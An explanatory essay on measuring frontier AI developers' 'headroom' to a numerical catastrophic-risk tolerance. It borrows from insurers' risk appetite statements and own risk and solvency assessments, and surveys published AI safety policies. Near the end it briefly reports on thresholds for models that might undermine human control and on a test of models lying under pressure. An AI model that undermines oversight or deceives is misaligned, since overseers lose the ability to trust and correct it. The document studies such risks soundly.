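# Headroom to a stated risk tolerance as a measure of frontier AI self-assessment

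## What headroom to a risk tolerance means

In risk management, headroom is the gap between the most risk an organisation says it will accept and the risk it estimates it is running now. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, could report its headroom much as an insurer does. It would declare a single limit on catastrophic risk, estimate its current risk in the same units, and publish the gap on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, so that outsiders could track how it changes.

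No single published proposal sets all of this out under the name "headroom", and the parts come from several sources. Regular self-assessment against a board's stated limits comes from insurance, where supervisors require an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out what a numerical limit on AI risk would have to specify. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described such a limit as a budget that a developer spends as its models grow more capable. The distinction between a developer's total risk and the risk it adds to a baseline follows *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025). The main source on how an estimate can mislead is *Open Problems in Frontier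 AI Risk Management*, a review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is a current example of scheduled publication, since its policy has required periodic public Risk Reports since February 2026.

### The terms

A risk tolerance is a level of risk that an organisation says it will not exceed. It is stated as the likelihood of a given severity of harm over a given period. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Other writers call the same thing a risk threshold, a risk limit or a tolerability limit.

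The tolerance is compared with an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. If a model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, but the developer's filters block nearly all requests for that help, the residual risk is the danger from the requests that get through.

Residual risk can be absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is the total risk from a developer's activity, regardless of what others do, such as the yearly chance that criminals use one of its models to shut down a power grid. Marginal risk is the risk the developer adds to a chosen baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, which adds very little risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Williams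 and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which makes their absolute probability hard to estimate, but that a comparison between two situations can still be informative.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer says it will need stronger safeguards, such as the point where a model can give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon.

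### The arithmetic

T is the tolerance and R is the current estimate, both expressed as probabilities of the same harm over the same period. Headroom can sensibly be expressed as the difference T − R, the ratio T/R, or the logarithm of the ratio, log₁₀(T/R), which counts factors of ten.

Suppose a developer tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of some catastrophe and estimates the actual chance at 1 in 100,000. The difference is 0.0001 − 0.00001 = 0.00009 a year. The ratio is 10, and its base-10 logarithm is 1. The developer has tenfold headroom, meaning its estimate would have to rise tenfold to reach the limit. The table keeps the same tolerance and varies the estimate.

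| Estimate R (per year) | T − R | T/R | log₁₀(T/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000099 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.0009 | 0.1 | −1 |

Between the top two rows the risk differs by a factor of ten, but T − R hardly changes, because it is close to T whenever R is well below T. The ratio still reflects the improvement. It also allows comparison across limits of very different sizes, since a tenfold margin means the risk is a tenth of the limit, whatever the limit is. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that makes a yearly likelihood above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, and a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels that treats only 1 in 100 billion as acceptable. A difference of 0.00005 would be a comfortable gap under the British limit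 but impossible under the Swiss one, because it is larger than the limit itself.

The difference is still useful because, unlike the ratio, it is additive. If the tolerance is a budget in Campos and colleagues' sense, T − R is the unused part. The developer in the example has 0.00009 left. A new model that adds 0.00005 to R would fit within that and would cut the headroom from tenfold to about 1.7-fold.

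Ratios have their own weakness because they can grow greatly when a tiny estimate is made even smaller. Revising R from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million increases the headroom from tenfold to a thousandfold, though the evidence may be far too weak to distinguish those two probabilities.

A reader also can't tell from the ratio alone whether the tolerance (T) or the estimated risk (R) changed. Since log₁₀(T/R) = log₁₀T − log₁₀R, any change in headroom splits exactly into a change in the tolerance and a change in the estimate. If a developer's estimated risk rises tenfold and it raises its tolerance tenfold in the same quarter, it reports the same headroom. T and R therefore have to appear next to the ratio every time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says an explicit tolerance is useful partly because it gives outsiders a reference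 point for seeing when standards weaken.

### What a developer has to fix before subtracting

T and R are comparable only if they refer to the same thing, and a good many choices go into that.

A risk tolerance starts with a harm and its severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues, who compared the two, note that OpenAI does not make clear what probability of severe harm it would accept. They found no tolerance combining severity with probability at any of the twelve developers they reviewed. Even if both companies stated probabilities, tenfold headroom at one would not be comparable to tenfold headroom at the other, because their severity thresholds differ.

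A limit can account for severity in different ways. One option is to cap the product of probability and severity. A 1% yearly chance of $100 million in damage and a 0.01% chance of $10 billion then count as equal, at $1 million a year each, though most people don't feel that way about disasters. Regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues describe allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Under a limit like that, headroom can differ at each severity, and a plant could have plenty for small accidents and none for large ones. If only one figure is reported, it would have to be the smallest.

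The estimate and the tolerance must also cover the same period. US aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour, which Campos and colleagues convert to one event per 114,155 plane-years. Comparing a yearly estimate with the hourly limit would give an error of a factor of almost 9,000. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of twelve months, to match the business cycle, but concede that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year window could miss it.

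Headroom depends just as much on which activities the tolerance covers. Suppose a developer runs ten models, each with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and checks each against a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. Every model has tenfold headroom, but if the risks are separate, they add up to about 1 in 10,000 and the company as a whole has no headroom. American rocket-launch rules are an example of how to handle this. Regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure), and later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is roughly the sum. An AI developer would have to say whether its limit applies to each model or to all of them together, and whether it includes models that only its own staff use.

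Scope also includes where harm occurs and how it is caused. A nuclear regulator can count people within a set number of miles of the plant, but a cyberattack can harm people anywhere, so a tolerance for AI probably has to cover the whole world. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting only direct effects as one possible rule for causation. This would include harm caused by a malicious user but exclude harm to workers displaced by AI.

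If the limit is on marginal risk, headroom depends on the baseline. Developers could measure against human performance, the world of 2023, their own previous model or a competitor's current one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent in specifying whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that already contains the riskiest models available. The second kind of baseline shifts as riskier models are released. If ten successive releases, from any mix of companies, each add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk left by the previous one, every release has tenfold headroom against a marginal tolerance of 1 in 10,000, but together they raise total yearly risk by the full 1 in 10,000. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. Including models that competitors are expected to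 release would make the problem worse, because each company could justify a reckless release by predicting that others will be reckless too.

The last choice is which statistic of R to compare with T. R is uncertain, so an honest estimate of it is a spread of values. Suppose the assessors' median is 1 in 100,000, but they think there is a 5% chance that the true figure is above 1 in 5,000, and their uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Using the median, headroom against a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 is tenfold. The mean is about 1 in 19,000, higher than the median because of the small chance of much larger values, and it gives headroom of slightly under twofold. At the 95th percentile, the developer exceeds its limit by a factor of two. The same beliefs produce all three results, and published estimates of AI-enabled cyber risk are wide enough for the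 choice to matter. The mean is arguably the best choice when T is a plain probability, because averaging over the possible values of R gives the overall probability. A cautious board might still prefer the 95th percentile, but it can't switch between statistics from one quarter to the next.

Another way to deal with error in the estimate is a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the limit and the permitted risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires one. According to Ziosi and colleagues' summary, the margin has to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. A threefold margin would lower the permitted risk in the worked example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000, and the headroom from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. A developer can legitimately report either headroom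 figure if it states whether the figure includes the margin. The Code also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", but nobody can calculate headroom from those.

Some industries use two limits, so a risk can be well below the upper limit and still exceed the lower one. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 has tenfold headroom to the upper limit, but its risk is still ten times the lower one.

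### Why a capability threshold is not a risk limit

The published policies of frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, and readers could easily mistake distance from a threshold for headroom. The vocabulary adds to the confusion, since OpenAI's 2023 framework, as Koessler and colleagues point out, called levels of model capability "risk thresholds".

A developer can test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The model's risk also depends on factors such as how many people want to do harm with it, how skilled they are, how well the safeguards hold, and how prepared everyone else is. Suppose two developers both tolerate a catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The first has a model past the threshold that would pose a risk of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards, but its safeguards remove 99% of that. The remaining risk is 1 in 100,000, so the developer has tenfold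 headroom. The second has a weaker model, below the threshold, and so has added no safeguards. If that model's risk is 1 in 5,000, the second developer is at twice its limit.

Connecting a capability threshold to a risk tolerance takes a risk model, which is a chain of steps from capability to harm with a probability or quantity on each step. Campos and colleagues argue that fixing any two of the tolerance, the capability level and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. In their example, which they label fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a specified level of security around it to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If a developer had derived its threshold this way, crossing it would mean that the old safeguards no longer left any headroom and that the new ones were meant to restore it. Stelling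 and colleagues found no developer that had justified its thresholds this way in advance.

Even a well-derived threshold goes out of date. If there are more attackers, or the software tools they combine with a model improve, the risk at a given test score rises. A model can therefore stay the same distance below its capability threshold for a year while its headroom to the risk limit disappears. Ten of the twelve developers in that review scored 10% or less on monitoring changes of this kind.

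## Insurers' risk appetite statements and self-assessments

An insurer's most important risk limit concerns its solvency. It collects premiums now and pays claims later, so its regulators worry most about a year bad enough to leave it unable to pay. The usual measure of that risk is the coverage ratio, which is the insurer's own funds (roughly assets minus liabilities) divided by the capital that regulation requires. Under the European Union's Solvency II Directive, the required capital, called the Solvency Capital Requirement, is an estimate of what the insurer would lose in a one-in-200 bad year, so an insurer with a ratio of 100% could just about absorb such a year. Boards usually set a higher minimum, and an insurer's headroom is its actual ratio minus that minimum.

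### From the board's statement to an underwriter's limit

The minimum ratio belongs in a risk appetite statement. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) is a good guide to these statements. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, wrote it mainly for the largest banks but intended it for insurers too. A firm starts from its risk capacity, the most risk it could take on before it ran short of the capital and cash that regulators demand or failed in its obligations to customers. Its appetite is the amount and kinds of risk it wants to take within that capacity. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help to draft the statement, and the board approves it. Managers then divide the total into limits for each business line and subsidiary. The chief risk officer regularly reports how the firm's risk profile,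 its actual exposure on a given date, compares with its appetite.

The Financial Stability Board avoids the word "tolerance" because writers use it in slightly different senses, but American insurance regulators do use it. NAIC (2022), the guidance manual of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, treats appetite as a company's general principles on risk-taking, often stated in words. Tolerances are the boundaries that follow from those principles, stated in numbers where possible, and limits are finer boundaries for a product, business line or type of risk.

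The board of a hypothetical European insurer that covers homes and ports against storms might state that the company seeks storm risk, because it understands storms, and intends to be able to pay every claim even after a terrible season. Two tolerances would make this specific: a coverage ratio of at least 150%, and a loss of no more than €150 million from any 1-in-250-year storm. An underwriter in the Rotterdam office would rarely think about either figure, but might have a limit of €40 million of cover on any one terminal.

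The Financial Stability Board wants firms to use measures that they can both aggregate and break down, because limits set at different levels are useful only if someone can add them up. If one business line needs a higher limit, the firm can lower another line's limit to keep the total unchanged. An AI developer could divide a company-wide limit among its models in the same way. The Financial Stability Board also advises firms not to set limits strictly by comparison with their peers, which is in some tension with marginal-risk limits that use competitors' models as the baseline.

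Directors could approve all of this without understanding it. The Financial Stability Board suggests that supervisors read board minutes for evidence that directors did more than "rubber stamp" what management gave them. It also observes that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better than boards that only receive or note it.

### What the self-assessment contains

Insurers regularly report where they stand in an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). Its legal basis in Europe is Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive, which appears in full in *Own risk and solvency assessment*, a rulebook page from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). Article 45 requires an insurer to work out how much capital it needs overall, given its particular risks, its strategy and its "approved risk tolerance limits", to check that it continuously meets the legal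 capital requirements, and to judge how far its real risks depart from the assumptions behind the legal requirement.

That last duty addresses a risk that a coverage ratio can hide. Suppose the legal formula assumes that an insurer's properties are fairly spread out, but the storm insurer has most of its ports on one stretch of coast. Its ratio could look excellent even though one storm could threaten the whole company. The insurer must acknowledge this risk in its ORSA.

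Article 45 requires insurers to repeat the assessment without delay after any significant change in their risks, and to report the results to the supervisor each time. It also bars using the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement. The supervisor can raise the requirement by other routes, but an alarming self-assessment does not raise it automatically, which probably makes insurers more candid. An AI developer that expected an automatic penalty for every high risk estimate would have a reason to produce low ones.

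EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015) add that insurers should carry out the assessment at least annually. They leave the method largely open, so a small insurer can use simple stress tests and a large one a complex capital model. The assessment can rest partly on judgement if the insurer explains its reasoning. It must cover risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation, as well as quantifiable ones.

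EIOPA is much stricter about the written record, which should let a qualified outsider evaluate the work. The insurer lists and justifies its assumptions, explains its choice of confidence level, and describes how it assessed uncertainty in its data and parameters. It estimates its capital needs, as an amount or a range, over one year and over a longer period. It also records its planned response to the results and how the board challenged them, because EIOPA expects directors to steer and challenge the assessment, including the assumptions behind the legal requirement.

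During the consultation, respondents objected that EU law did not prescribe this much documentation and stress testing. EIOPA kept both, arguing that insurers can't prepare for bad developments if their scenarios don't include any. It also said that the results should affect how an insurer manages its capital, plans its business and designs its products, and warned that just producing a report or filling in templates is not enough to comply.

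The American self-assessment is similar. NAIC's manual exempts an insurer that writes less than $500 million in premiums a year if its group writes less than $1 billion. Other insurers provide a summary report each year, compare the capital they need to cover their risks with the previous year's figure, and explain the change. NAIC calls any available capital above that need "excess capital", which is headroom in dollars.

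The American report has two weaknesses. The chief risk officer signs it to attest only that the insurer applies the risk management process it describes and that the board has received a copy, and nobody vouches for the figures. State law also keeps the report confidential because it contains business plans, so the public can't follow an insurer's ORSA from one year to the next.

Some of the detailed European guidance may soon be removed. In April 2026 EIOPA opened its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), which covers the ORSA guidelines among others. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe, counts about 83 proposed deletions among 294 guidelines, with the new set due to take effect on 30 January 2027. EIOPA argues for the deletions partly on the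 grounds that insurers now follow some of the guidelines out of habit. The actuaries reply that insurers may keep the habit only because the guidelines exist. Their worry seems reasonable, and it would apply more strongly to AI developers, who have had much less time to form habits.

### A worked example

Suppose the storm insurer has own funds of €1.85 billion and a capital requirement of €1.0 billion. Its coverage ratio is 1.85 ÷ 1.0, or 185%, and its headroom to the board's floor of 150% is 35 percentage points. Over the next year the requirement rises to €1.2 billion, with €120 million of the increase coming from new port business and €80 million from a correction to the storm model.

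| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Own funds | €1.85bn | €1.85bn |
| Capital requirement | €1.0bn | €1.2bn |
| Coverage ratio | 185% | 154% |
| Headroom to the 150% floor | 35 points | 4 points |
| Own funds above the floor | €350m | €50m |
| Coverage ratio after a €150m storm loss | 170% | 142% |

The insurer has lost no money, but a 20% rise in the requirement has used up almost nine-tenths of its headroom. The bottom row is a simple stress test that holds the requirement constant. Last year the company could have suffered the largest storm loss its board tolerates and stayed well above the floor. The same loss this year would take it below the floor, so its two tolerances are no longer consistent.

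The figures also give the ratio T/R, where T is the largest requirement the insurer can tolerate and R is the actual requirement. With €1.85 billion of own funds and a floor of 150%, T is €1.85 billion ÷ 1.5, or about €1.23 billion. T/R has fallen from 1.23 to 1.03.

Part of the fall came from the insurer's choice to take more risk by writing cover for more ports. The rest came from the model correction, which concerns risk the insurer already carried, so last year's requirement should have been €1.08 billion and last year's ratio about 171%. A board that saw only the two headroom figures could not tell how much of the fall came from new risk and how much from correcting the model.

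The Financial Stability Board wants managers to be able to act in time on exposures that are "close to or exceed" the limits. Firms can put this into practice with an amber trigger some way before the limit and a red one at the limit itself. The storm insurer's board might set amber at 165% and red at 150%, with these duties:

| Coverage ratio | Status | What managers must do |
|---|---|---|
| 165% or more | Green | Report at the usual times. |
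| 150% to 165% | Amber | Tell the chief executive and the board, repeat the ORSA, hold back new storm business, and propose a way back above 165%. |
| Below 150% | Red | Escalate at once. The board sets dated remedies, such as suspending the dividend, buying reinsurance or raising capital, and the company notifies its supervisor. |
| Below 100% | Legal breach | Answer to the supervisor, because the company no longer meets the Solvency Capital Requirement. |

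At 154% the insurer is in amber. To return to 165% it could raise €130 million of new capital, or buy enough reinsurance to cut the requirement by about €79 million. Managers can also ignore a trigger, as JPMorgan's breaches of its own trading limits in 2012 showed.

### A form that an AI developer could file

The insurer's report can be summarized in seven lines, which an AI developer could also fill in. In the invented example below, the harm is an attack anywhere in the world that kills at least 1,000 people and in which any of the company's models gave substantial help. The limit covers all the models combined, including those only staff use.

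| Line | Storm insurer | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Coverage ratio of at least 150%, unchanged | At most 1 in 10,000 a year, unchanged |
| Estimate | 154% | 1 in 20,000 a year (mean) |
| Range | 142% after a €150m storm loss | 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 5,000 a year (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Headroom | 4 points | Twofold at the mean; at the 95th percentile, risk is twice the limit |
| Change and cause | Down 31 points: €120m of the higher requirement from new ports, €80m from a model correction | Down from fivefold: 0.00002 a year from a new model, 0.00001 from a correction to the estimated failure rate of existing filters |
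| Triggers | Amber below 165%, red below 150%; now amber | Amber below threefold, red below onefold; now amber |
| Sign-off | Chief risk officer signs for the process; record of the board's challenge | Named executive signs for the process and the figures; record of the board's challenge |

The headroom line carries over easily, since it is only arithmetic. The line for change and cause does too, and it may be the most useful one to outsiders. In the example, a third of the increase in risk comes from filters that had never worked as well as the developer believed. Last quarter's headroom was therefore about 3.3-fold, not the fivefold the developer reported. A developer that had to publish such corrections would gradually build a record of how accurate its estimates were.

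Insurers are still debating how much detail this line should contain. The papers for NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026) include a draft manual that mentions insurers who send regulators a version of their self-assessment with every edit marked. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, wanted this mention removed because readers might dwell on trivial edits and miss significant risks. Attributing the change in the estimate to a few numbered causes, as in the table, would largely avoid this problem.

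The same draft asks insurers to show how each material risk contributes to the total capital they need. The life insurers called such an allocation artificial. Their objection has some force, because an insurer's separate risks rarely all go wrong in the same year. The insurer therefore needs less capital for all of them together than the sum of what each would need alone, and dividing that saving among the risks is somewhat arbitrary. AI developers could break down their estimates more easily, because the probabilities of separate, rare routes to the same catastrophe very nearly add up to the total. A developer could list each route under the estimate.

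The comparison with insurance is weakest for the estimate. A storm insurer has decades of claims to work from. In comments on the draft, Julie Lederer, an actuary at Missouri's insurance department, described how a company can simulate thousands of years of losses and find the loss in a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 year. Companies without such a model can write out perhaps ten scenarios for the next twelve months, from the most likely to a very bad shock, and work out the cost of each. An AI developer could write such scenarios, but Lederer's scenario method mainly gives the size of each loss, and a limit like the one in the table needs a probability for an event that has never happened. The range line would have to show how weak the evidence is, and it should probably appear next to the estimate wherever the developer publishes it.

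An AI developer can adopt an insurer's triggers but only some of its remedies. An insurer can legitimately restore headroom by raising new capital, which increases T and makes policyholders safer because the capital pays for losses. A developer has no comparable option, since holding more capital doesn't make a pathogen less deadly. If it raises T, it has decided to accept more risk on other people's behalf. Its amber and red duties therefore have to act on R. At amber, the company might be barred from releasing a more capable model without a board vote and might have to repeat the assessment within a month. At red, it might have to withdraw the model or the feature responsible until the estimate is back under the limit.

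The sign-off needs to be stronger than the American original, because a signature that covers only the process would let an executive truthfully attest to a careful procedure even if nobody believed the resulting figure. The Financial Stability Board also wants internal audit or another independent assessor to examine the whole framework periodically, including the techniques for measuring risk. A developer could attach that assessor's findings to the form. A developer that releases several models a year would need to file more often than insurers do, and again whenever a release or a discovery changes the estimate significantly.

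An insurer chooses its floor of 150%, but the law defines the capital requirement that counts as 100%. It fixes the severity of the bad year, the insurer calculates the requirement with a standard formula or an internal model that has to meet legal conditions, and a supervisor receives the results. A developer filling in this form would choose the harm, the limit, the method and the triggers itself, although the EU Code of Practice and some US state laws now oblige it to report certain things. A legal definition doesn't guarantee correct figures. FIN-FSA's *Administrative fine of EUR 80,000 imposed on Fennia Life Insurance Ltd* (2026), a notice from Finland's financial supervisor, reports that the insurer gave the supervisor incorrect information about its capital requirement and solvency ratio for more than eight years. The supervisor could call that information incorrect because the law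 defines the requirement, but no such definition exists yet for a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

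## Proposals for a numerical risk limit in frontier AI

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider the risk from a model intolerable. Each company could define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by other factors, and most of those that published policies chose capabilities. Later that year, Koessler and colleagues made the first full argument for limits on risk itself.

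One proposal is for a developer to define risk limits, use them to help decide where to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Its proponents prefer this indirect approach because evaluators can measure capabilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate risk.

A developer could also compare its risk estimate directly with the limit before a large training run or a release. Koessler and colleagues think the result should inform the decision without determining it, at least until estimates improve. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have the power to veto the project. Zero headroom would therefore start a review but not automatically end the project.

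This leaves the developer a lot of discretion. Under the proposal, a company could keep a capability threshold even after finding that it permits more risk than the company's limit allows, because the capability is very useful or the estimate looks unreliable. A company under commercial pressure could nearly always find one of those reasons. If it published its headroom, outsiders would at least know that it had exceeded its limit and could ask why it carried on.

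### Arguments for and against a limit

A company that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to judge the model's risk acceptable, however high it is. That is harder to do if the company has already written down how much risk it would accept. A limit also helps ensure that the risk estimate affects what the company does, since without one it can commission a risk assessment and then proceed as planned.

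Koessler and colleagues admit that a developer that can't change the limit has more reason to lower its risk estimate, and AI risk estimates involve enough judgement to make that easy. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies use more outside assessors, and that each assessor estimate only one step of a scenario, so that nobody controls the final figure. For a biological attack, separate people would assess how much a model helps with having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Splitting the work doesn't help much if all the assessors are biased in the same direction, so using outside assessors probably matters more. If the overall risk is the product of five probabilities and each assessor's estimate is 30% too low, the result is about a sixth of what it should be, and reported headroom is nearly six times too large.

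Limits could also make safety spending more consistent. Capability thresholds for hacking and for biology have no common unit, so a developer might unknowingly accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths in one area while allowing only 1 in 100,000 in the other. Expressing both risks in expected deaths would reveal the mismatch. But the authors concede that estimates alone would do this, so the argument mostly supports estimating risk rather than setting a limit.

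A numerical limit appeals to regulators because it doesn't prescribe safeguards that may soon be obsolete. Companies can find the cheapest way to stay under it. The regulator then has to judge whether each company's risk estimate is sound, and may need to produce its own.

The most serious objection is that the risk estimates aren't good enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare and extreme, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues reply that developers can collect data on near misses and small harms, and can give the limit less weight in the meantime. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to release a model, who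 can consider other evidence. It helps less with headroom, which is calculated only from the limit and the estimate.

Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, in that nobody can foresee all its uses or hold the supplier responsible for them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) makes a similar argument, contrasting AI's large and growing range of applications with fields such as aerospace engineering. Koessler and colleagues answer that courts face the same problem when they decide which consequences of an act someone is liable for, and that regulators can likewise specify which effects count. They think limits make most sense where a single event could cause large-scale harm and the developer supplies users directly.

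People also disagree about the values involved, such as how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Proponents of a numerical limit reply that companies already settle these questions implicitly each time they release a model. Leaving the limit unstated doesn't avoid the disagreement, and if agreement will take a long time, that is a reason to start early.

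### How other industries chose their levels

Koessler and colleagues found no good general guide to choosing a level of acceptable risk, so they looked at what regulators had done. Some regulators considered risks that people already accept, such as the risk of driving. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor, and consulted the public. Most regulators seem simply to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year.

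Regulators agree far less about accidents that kill many people. For 1,000 deaths, the yearly likelihood they call acceptable ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to a Sandia National Laboratories survey cited in the paper. The British transport limit is at the lenient end and the Swiss limit is at the strict end. The levels the two countries call unacceptable, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion, are also a factor of 100,000 apart. Some of the gap may come from differences in what each limit covers.

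The AI developer in the invented form above estimated a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. That risk is half the British "unacceptable" level, which would give the developer twofold headroom, but it is 50 times the British "acceptable" level and 5 million times the Swiss one. A developer free to choose which industry's limit to copy could therefore largely choose the headroom it reports.

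Shipping regulators are among the few who have tried a systematic cost-benefit analysis. They started with aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Using airlines' revenue as a measure of aviation's benefits, they worked out how much benefit society seemed to require in exchange for each expected death, then applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need an analysis of this kind because no other industry has comparable potential benefits, but they doubt that revenue would reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

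In many industries, an operator whose risk falls between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable level must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A developer under this duty would have to keep cutting risk even with tenfold headroom, whereas one with only an upper limit could treat headroom as room for more risk. Critics find the "grossly disproportionate" standard vague and say it can stifle innovation.

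### Turning a tolerance into paired indicators

A company can't directly measure a yearly probability of catastrophe, so Campos and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit SaferAI, propose turning the risk tolerance into pairs of indicators that it can measure. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model could be, for example by its performance on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of harmful requests they block. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold.

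The hacking tasks need to be informative about real attacks. The proposed method is a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts would judge which tasks a model must be able to complete to raise a cybercrime group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points.

In the following example, the ten-point figure comes from Campos and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose a developer tolerates a 1% chance a year that its model enables an attack costing $500 million or more. Its new model completes the experts' tasks, and 50 criminal groups would try to use it. Without safeguards, a ten-point increase in each group's chance of success would lead to about five additional break-ins a year (50 × 0.10). If one break-in in 50 costs that much, the expected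 number of such attacks is 0.1 a year, which means roughly a 10% chance of at least one. The safeguards would have to deny useful help to nine in ten groups to bring that chance down to 1%.

Under the resulting pair, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of the groups if the model completes these tasks. This percentage changes with the other numbers.

| Situation | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
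|---|---|
| Original example | 90% |
| The model adds 20 percentage points instead of 10 | 95% |
| 100 groups try instead of 50 | 95% |
| The developer tolerates 0.1% a year instead of 1% | 99% |

If tests in the original example show that the safeguards stop 95% of groups, the remaining risk is about 0.5% a year and the developer has twofold headroom. The tests don't measure how many groups will try or how often a break-in becomes a disaster. If 200 groups tried, the risk would be about 2% a year, twice the limit, even with the same test results.

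Campos and colleagues are stricter than Koessler and her co-authors when safeguards can't reach their threshold. They say the developer must then stop development until the safeguards can. Few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, they note, so in practice a developer would have to stay within its tolerance mostly by limiting what its models can do. To reduce delays, they recommend setting the tolerance and the pairs before the final training run, so that only the capability tests and open-ended red-teaming (a search for dangers nobody had thought of) remain. Choosing the numbers early also makes it harder for a developer to fit them to the model it has built.

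### What developers have written down

Stelling and colleagues, also at SaferAI, turned this framework into 65 criteria and used them to grade the published safety policies of twelve companies. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". One of two researchers first scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

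Meta scored 22% on defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine companies scored below 10%. Meta earned almost all of its score by describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, but it gives no probability for them. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach any criteria for acceptable risk to its misalignment thresholds, which concern models that might undermine human control. Almost no company described seeking outside guidance on its tolerance or justified departing from the norms of other industries.

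A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in the assessment would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes tolerances. A developer can copy a competitor's risk officer role or audit process, but it would have to work out a numerical tolerance for itself.

These grades should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded published commitments, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. They checked whether a policy included each item, not whether the item was any good, so a developer could earn credit for stating a recklessly high tolerance. SaferAI also wrote the framework behind the criteria and helped G42, which came third, write its policy. None of this affects the basic finding about tolerances, since any reader can check whether a policy states a probability.

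xAI did publish two numerical limits of a different kind in its August 2025 policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares five developers' policies with the EU Code of Practice. xAI's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

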